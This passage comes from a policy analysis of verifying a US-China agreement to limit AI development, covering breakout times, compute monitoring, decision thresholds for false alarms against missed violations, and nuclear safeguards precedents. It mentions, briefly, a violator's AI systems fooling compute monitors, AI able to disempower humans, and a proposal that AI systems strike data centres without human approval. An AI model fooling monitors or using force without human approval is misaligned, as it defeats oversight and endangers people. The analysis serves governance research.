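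How long a violator needs depends mainly on whether a shortage of chips would slow the research loop. If it would, a project with half a percent of the world's computing power is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else, and a warning that arrives a month late is still useful. If better software alone could drive the loop, even a small hidden stock of chips might be enough for it to do so. Davidson concedes that without Plan A's extra chips, computing bottlenecks might prevent a software-driven explosion.

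Leaders' beliefs about the value of a small lead also affect whether an agreement exists. Daley points out that a country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival. If both parties signed, that is modest evidence that neither expected this at the time, though either could change its mind after a breakthrough.

### Ways to lengthen breakout time

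The draft by Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten consider consolidation central to a reliable system because an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from one point, but they found it in only one of the eight proposals they compared. However, consolidation covers only the chips that inspectors know about.

Consolidation also does little against open cheating, which nuclear scholars call sprinting. If China expelled the inspectors and used all of its roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents for one run at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 25 hours and 10^27 in about ten days. Coordinating a real run at that scale would be harder than this estimate assumes, but the other side would still have very little time to respond.

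Plan A would put each country's data centres within its rival's reach, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's if the agreement failed. Davidson doubts that the parties could detect a violation and destroy the chips fast enough, or that they would go through with it when both would lose most of their data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the lack of steps between suspecting a violation and destroying the sites, and asks whether the plan is a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would conflict with the November 2026 understanding between Trump and Xi, which, according to Bessent, keeps humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Nobody could then stop the response to a false alarm.

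A related idea, deterrence by sabotage, relies on rivals attacking any project that seems close to dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the idea's proponents underestimate how hard it is for rivals to observe each other's projects.

Breakout time is inversely proportional to the number of chips that stay hidden. Cutting the hidden stock from 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents raises the time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP from 29 days to 290. Keeping the stock that low gets harder as the world builds more chips. To hold it below 100,000, monitors have to account for 99.5% of a world total of 20 million chips, but 99.95% of 200 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, so a covert site that can still obtain new chips becomes faster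 without drawing more power.

Davidson would start by halting the growth of computing and letting capabilities advance slowly through software. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* agrees that limits on computing would be easier to enforce. But software is easier to steal than chips, so more of the permitted progress could reach covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of all progress if companies had to publish their research, and 7% under strict secrecy. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the permitted work was safe.

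Monitoring during training lets the defender start responding earlier. Daley recommends continuous checks, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance. A fast power meter could flag many training runs within a day, but only where a party has allowed one, and a violator's own AI systems might find ways to fool it. The defender also has to respond quickly. In Gan's example, taking a month to respond moves the point at which the agreement stops being worth keeping from month 19 to around month 15, and taking two months moves it to around month 11.

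Monitoring can deter violations even if it can't stop all of them. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32% chance of being discovered in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, though a party that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

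## Deciding when to raise the alarm: false alarms against missed violations

A government short of time may have to decide whether to act when the probability of a violation is still only 20%. The right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed violation, and people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about those harms.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability of a violation, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_MV the cost of a missed violation. Each cost is the difference between how things turn out after the error and how they would have turned out after the right decision. If the government acts, it is wrong only when there is no violation, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × C_MV. Acting is better when

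p × C_MV > (1 − p) × C_FA

which rearranges to

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_MV)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a missed violation is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, and to 1% if it is 99 times as harmful. The government in earlier examples that accused whenever the probability passed 50% was therefore treating the two errors as equally harmful, which few real governments would do.

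The formula applies only when acting on a real violation prevents the harm. Suppose a missed violation does 9 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the response would stop the violator only half the time. Acting on a real violation then prevents, on average, only 4.5 times the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. So a short breakout time does not always justify acting on weaker evidence, because there is less to gain from acting if the violator will finish before any response takes effect.

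Analysts can estimate p, the probability of a violation, but political leaders have to judge how bad a false alarm or a missed violation would be, which depends on trade, alliances and what the leaders most fear. If both groups adjust for the same fear, it is counted twice. For example, if an analyst raises an estimate from 8% to 15% because a missed violation would be a disaster, and the minister has already lowered the threshold for acting for that reason, the government will act on evidence that neither of them would have thought sufficient.

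### Why each response has its own threshold

Acting can mean anything from asking a private question to sabotaging a data centre. Responses differ in how much they harm an innocent party and how much harm they prevent if the party is guilty. To find the threshold for a given response, a government can replace C_MV in the formula with the harm the response would prevent. The table gives example thresholds calculated this way from invented numbers, on a scale where an undetected violation does 1,000 units of harm.

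| Response | Harm done if the party is innocent | Harm prevented if it is guilty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Request for access | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Public accusation and sanctions | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Sabotage of the site | 2,400 | 800 | 75% |

These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. A government that puts the probability of a violation at 45% could accuse the party, but it could also ask for access first. Compared with asking first, accusing the party immediately would prevent 100 more units of harm if it is guilty and cause 395 more if it is innocent, so an immediate accusation is the better choice only when the probability is above 395/495, or about 80%.

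The option of requesting an inspection, which does less damage than an accusation, raises the probability of a violation needed to justify accusing, as long as there is time to try the request first. If a violator could finish before inspectors were let in, the request might prevent only 50 units of harm instead of 500. An accusation would then be the better choice when the probability of a violation was above 42%.

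### Error rates in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit error rates for decades. In 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals for the quantity of material that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, and the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center.

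The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms gives 1% as an example of the false-alarm probability the agency usually chooses. Inspectors set this figure before they run the test. The glossary also lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities, which determine how many items inspectors check. The detection rate they achieve can be lower because a measurement may miss a defect.

An alarm from a test with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a likelihood ratio of 90, compared with 18 for the satellite screen in the example case. Even at the lowest level, where the test would miss four violations in five, the ratio would be 20. An alarm from a detector that misses most violations can still be strong evidence if false alarms are rare, but the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence of compliance.

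The same measurements can produce quite different error rates, depending on the threshold for raising an alarm. Inspectors compare the amount of material unaccounted for at a plant with the usual size of measurement errors. They treat a loss as significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations of that error, depending on the false-alarm rate they want. If a plant has really lost an amount equal to three standard deviations, and measurement errors are normally distributed, inspectors will miss the loss about 16% of the time with a threshold of two standard deviations and half the time with a threshold of three.

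| Inspectors raise an alarm above | Chance of catching the real loss | Chance of a false alarm at an honest plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 84% | 2.3% |
| 3 standard deviations | 50% | 0.1% |

At some plants the measurement error is too large for either limit to work well. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's paper estimates that a country with a large declared reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If inspectors accounted for 99% of China's roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the other 28,000 could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, more than three times the limit in the example case.

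The 1% false-alarm rate is also meant for deciding when to investigate, not when to accuse. The IAEA keeps it low to limit how many discrepancies its inspectors must investigate. A government that accused a party every time such a test gave an alarm would soon make a false accusation, because 100 honest sites tested once a year would produce at least one false alarm in 63% of years.

### False alarms over ten years

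A small yearly risk also adds up. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

In an agreement between two rivals, each government watches the other, so either could raise one.

| Yearly chance of a false alarm by one government | At least one in ten years | With two governments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
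| 10% | 65% | 88% |

To keep the ten-year risk of a false alarm for one government to 5%, the yearly chance has to be about 0.5%. Time also gives an agency more opportunities to catch a continuing violation, but repeated searches help less than they would if they were independent.

### The flagged building

In the example case, there is a violation only if the building holds an undeclared AI cluster, the cluster is training a model, and the training run uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

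The satellite flag is evidence only for the cluster. If 1 in 100 comparable buildings hides a cluster, and the screen has the detection and false-alarm rates assumed earlier, the flag raises the probability of a cluster to 15%. The analyst gives even odds that a cluster is training and a 19% chance that such a run exceeds the limit, so the probability of a violation is

15% × 50% × 19% = about 1.5%

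| Share of comparable buildings that hide a cluster | Probability of a cluster after the flag | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 6% |

The earlier count of flagged buildings, which allowed for more innocent clusters, gave an upper limit of 8%, so the two methods roughly agree. American intelligence analysts would call 1.5% "almost no chance" and 6% "very unlikely".

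At a 1.5% probability of violation, a response beats doing nothing if it would prevent more than about 66 times the harm it would do to an innocent party. A request for access could plausibly pass that test, because a day's visit by a few inspectors would be a small burden and could stop a violation while the run is still going. The required ratio falls to about 15 at the top of the probability range and rises to 500 at the bottom, where the analyst might reasonably check a few more satellite pictures and take no further action.

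A public accusation would almost certainly fail. Even at a 6% chance of a violation, a government that accused the owner of every such building would be wrong about 15 times for each time it was right. A leader who thinks a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false accusation would, by the simple formula, accuse whenever the chance was above 1%. But that leader should ask for access first, because the request would bring most of the benefit of an accusation and do a small fraction of the harm.

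In about 85 of 100 cases like this one, inspectors would find no AI chips and could close the case. In the other 15, the probability of a violation would rise to about 10%. If a power meter then detected training, the probability would rise to about 19%, and checking the type of chip and the operator's logs would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty.

The party might also refuse an inspection. Suppose that 80% of violators would turn inspectors away, and so would 20% of innocent parties, because the building houses classified work or because they resent the request. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of a violation from 1.5% to about 6%. That is a reason to press harder, but it is far too low to support a finding of violation. If the agreement obliged parties to admit inspectors, the refusal would itself be a breach, and the government could say so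 without claiming to know what was inside.

### Why a missed violation might be worse

Proponents of a halt to advanced AI development think some missed violations would cause irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues distinguish between catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or mass unemployment, and the creation of AI systems able to disempower humans permanently. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least that probability to an outcome as bad as extinction. A decisive lead for one country could also be irreversible, even if that country kept control of its AI.

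Nuclear inspectors have learned from their failures. Safeguards largely failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991, and the programme's discovery led to the Additional Protocol. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has generally improved in bursts after crises like this one. But if the first serious missed violation of an AI agreement produced a system that nobody could control, there might be no chance to improve detection afterwards.

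This argument justifies a low threshold, but its proponents still have to say how low. If they treat extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and they would have to act on every warehouse with a large electricity bill. If they treat the harm as finite, they also have to estimate how much a missed violation raises the probability of catastrophe. Suppose catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and one missed violation would raise its probability by one percentage point. The expected harm from a missed violation is then 10 times the harm from a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9%.

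The harm from a missed violation also depends on the agreement's terms. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP because they regard larger ones as steps towards superintelligence. In the example case, a party may train a model of any size as long as it declares the run. If a violation is missed, the other side loses some warning, but the party could have trained the same model legally by declaring it.

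A false alarm could also lead to extinction if it destroys the agreement and the parties go back to racing. The formula should therefore include the risk of extinction for both errors. That risk favours a low threshold only if a missed violation is more likely than a false alarm to lead to extinction.

### Why a false alarm might be worse

False alarms weaken an agreement even when it survives them. Suppose a party faces a penalty S if its rival accuses it. The rival accuses it with probability d if it cheats and with probability f if it complies. Complying pays only if

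(d − f) × S > gain from cheating

If a violator has a 90% chance of being accused (d) and a compliant government has a 5% chance (f), the threat of accusation deters any violation worth less than 85% of the penalty. If f rises to 40%, the threat deters only violations worth less than half the penalty, because complying does less to protect a government from accusation.

The immediate damage from a false alarm can also be very large. The United States used its mistaken finding about Iraq's weapons to justify an invasion in 2003. Under an AI agreement, a false accusation could lead an innocent party to expel inspectors and start the large training run that its rival had accused it of hiding.

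The most harmful false alarm would probably be an attack on an innocent project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries hold back from projects that alarm their rivals because the rivals could sabotage them. The possible responses range from espionage through cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not advocating attacks. They recognise that a country might hit a data centre that only serves consumers, and suggest inspections to reduce that risk.

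*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may come about by default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and could sabotage them. Each side would face the same problem as the analyst with the flagged building, but without a right of access. A country that sabotaged sites on a 6% probability of violation would hit about 15 innocent sites for every violating one. If it waited for 75%, satellite images alone would never reach that threshold in the example case, and a violator who knew this would have little to fear.

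One of the three, Alexandr Wang, is the executive who claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which was probably about double the real number. The error did little harm as a talking point on television, but it would matter much more if governments were using the figure to choose targets.

Mistakes can also happen lower down the chain of command. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that under AI deterrence, as with nuclear weapons, there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". But it adds that a race would also raise the risk of escalation, and that deterrence might at least buy time for safety research, so this danger alone doesn't show that racing is better.

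Nuclear deterrence also has clearer signals. The critique *AI 2040* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, and that each side knows the other can detect it. For dangerous AI, the signal would come from a panel of experts who seldom agree. A government that wanted to destroy its rival's computing for another reason, perhaps because its own economy depended less on chips, could easily find an expert to give it an excuse. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose deal would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest better procedures.

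### How likely each outcome is

One Plan A author gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously declining within ten years. The co-author who gave a covert project about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal expects slightly better outcomes after a breakdown than after a successful covert project, but still considers breakdown the greater risk because it is so much more likely.

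The 50% includes every way an agreement can end, not just false alarms. A new government may dislike it, the parties may quarrel over its wording, or a true accusation may bring it down. If the risk is constant, 50% over ten years is a little under 7% a year. If false accusations account for a fifth of that, eliminating them all would lower the ten-year risk from 50% to about 43%, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the risk in place.

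These estimates also don't give the ratio of costs that the formula needs. To get that ratio, a government has to estimate how often each error would lead to the outcome it fears. The table assumes that breakdown and a successful covert project are equally bad.

| Chance that a false accusation ends the agreement | Chance that a missed violation lets a covert project overtake | Threshold for accusing |
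|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% |

The flagged building probably belongs near the bottom row. It could hold about 15,400 H100s, less than a thousandth of the world's frontier chips, which would hardly be enough on their own to overtake anyone. A hidden stock of a million chips might belong in the top row. So neither error is worse in general. A missed violation is probably worse under a strict halt, when a further training run might produce something uncontrollable, while a false accusation is probably worse under a rule that only requires declarations.

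### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Engineering cannot supply the costs in the formula. Daley argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence limits the choice, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion takes effort and resources, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In 1963, for example, Moscow offered three test-ban inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, but seismologists had derived neither number.

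Daley draws on *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), in which the political scientist Nancy Gallagher asked why governments had agreed on verification for some arms control accords but not for others. One dispute concerned a real technique for muffling an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and said that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep everything else hidden. Both sides made technical claims, but their preferred standards for how much risk of evasion to accept did not follow from those claims.

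*The politics of verification* (1993) is harsher about the opponents. It says they misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring, called these uncertainties a fatal flaw and delayed progress towards a complete ban. The main obstacle, it says, was that several administrations did not want a ban. A similarly titled article, *Politics of verification*, finds exaggeration on both sides. Supporters often said that satellites could read Soviet licence plates, while opponents produced long lists of violations and frightening scenarios. Nearly all the relevant information was secret, so the public could not tell who was right.

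The standard can also change when the treaties do not. During the 1970s the United States required "adequate" verification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which put more weight on inspections inside the other country, and concluded that the provisions of two 1970s agreements were not good enough.

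Opponents of an AI agreement would find plenty to use against it. The analyst's finding for the flagged building could accurately be described as "almost certainly compliant", "a violation cannot be excluded" or "the risk could be 30 times higher than the lowest estimate". Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. He also describes a loop in which a party limits access because it fears spying, the limits leave more doubt, opponents use the doubt to demand more access, and the demand makes the party fear spying more.

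The argument would be harder to exploit if the parties settled the numbers first, as the IAEA's advisers tried to do. They could agree, for example, that the system should detect a run above 10^26 FLOP with 90% probability before it finishes, and that each government should keep its risk of a false accusation below 0.5% a year. An opponent would then have to propose a different number and defend it. Daley recommends testing the methods against threats agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication, but concedes that this would only slow the loop. An international group of experts needed two decades to do similar work for nuclear tests.

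### Whether graduated responses remove the dilemma

A government that can take a small first step doesn't have to choose between making an accusation and staying silent. The IAEA's rules set out gradual steps. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the agency can carry out a special inspection without suspecting a violation, if the information a country has supplied is not adequate for the agency to do its job. If the agency suspects non-compliance, the Director General informs its Board of Governors. If the Board finds that there is a case to answer, it informs the member states and the United Nations, which decide on a response. The IAEA follows the same steps when it cannot verify that no material has gone missing.

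For AI, Daley suggests enhanced inspections or the suspension of mutual market access as intermediate penalties. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes agreeing in advance on warning signs and the slowdowns they would trigger. For instance, specified kinds of development would slow or pause if AI systems began doing much more of the research on their successors, or if a developer's use of chips rose unusually fast. One advantage is that nobody would need to accuse anyone of a violation. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance is the sensible choice.

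Small steps have little downside only if governments use them honestly. A government could request access to a compliant site just to see how its rival builds data centres. Even an honest inspection yields information that future AI systems may be able to exploit, and Daley expects the inspected party to assume that they will. He wants monitoring designed so that inspectors can determine compliance without learning anything else, and so that the host can check what information they took away. It is unknown whether this would work against a determined government.

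The parties could instead ration requests, but they would have to expect most to turn up nothing. If each request concerns a site with a 1.5% probability of a violation, five requests a year would turn up no violation in 93% of years, and fifty requests over ten years would have only about a 53% chance of turning up at least one. A host government could easily present forty-nine fruitless visits as harassment, and a hostile legislature at home could easily call them proof that the inspectors were incompetent.

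A violator can also use each step to gain time. Suppose the parties allow 7 days to answer a question, 14 to arrange access, 7 to run a power meter and 14 to examine logs. At the flagged building, these 42 days would end on day 132. If the cluster is doing one continuous run, the chance that it has passed the limit would rise from 19% to 34% over that period. With 100,000 hidden chips, which could reach the limit in 29 days, the violator would finish before the inspectors got to the logs.

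A temporary shutdown during the dispute would remove the benefit of delay. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 15,400 chips costs about $740,000 a day, or $31 million for the 42 days. The government requesting the shutdown could promise to pay this if the site turned out to be innocent, which would reduce the harm of a false alarm and discourage requests made only to spy. But money would not compensate a party that needed the computers for its defence. Nor would shutting down one building stop a run that has moved to another.

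Graduated responses therefore help most at sites like the flagged building, where there is time for several modest steps and each one brings much better evidence. They help least against a large hidden project that could finish within weeks. In that case, the government may have to choose between making an accusation on a probability of 20% and waiting for evidence that arrives too late, so it needs to decide beforehand whether it would rather risk a false alarm or a missed violation.
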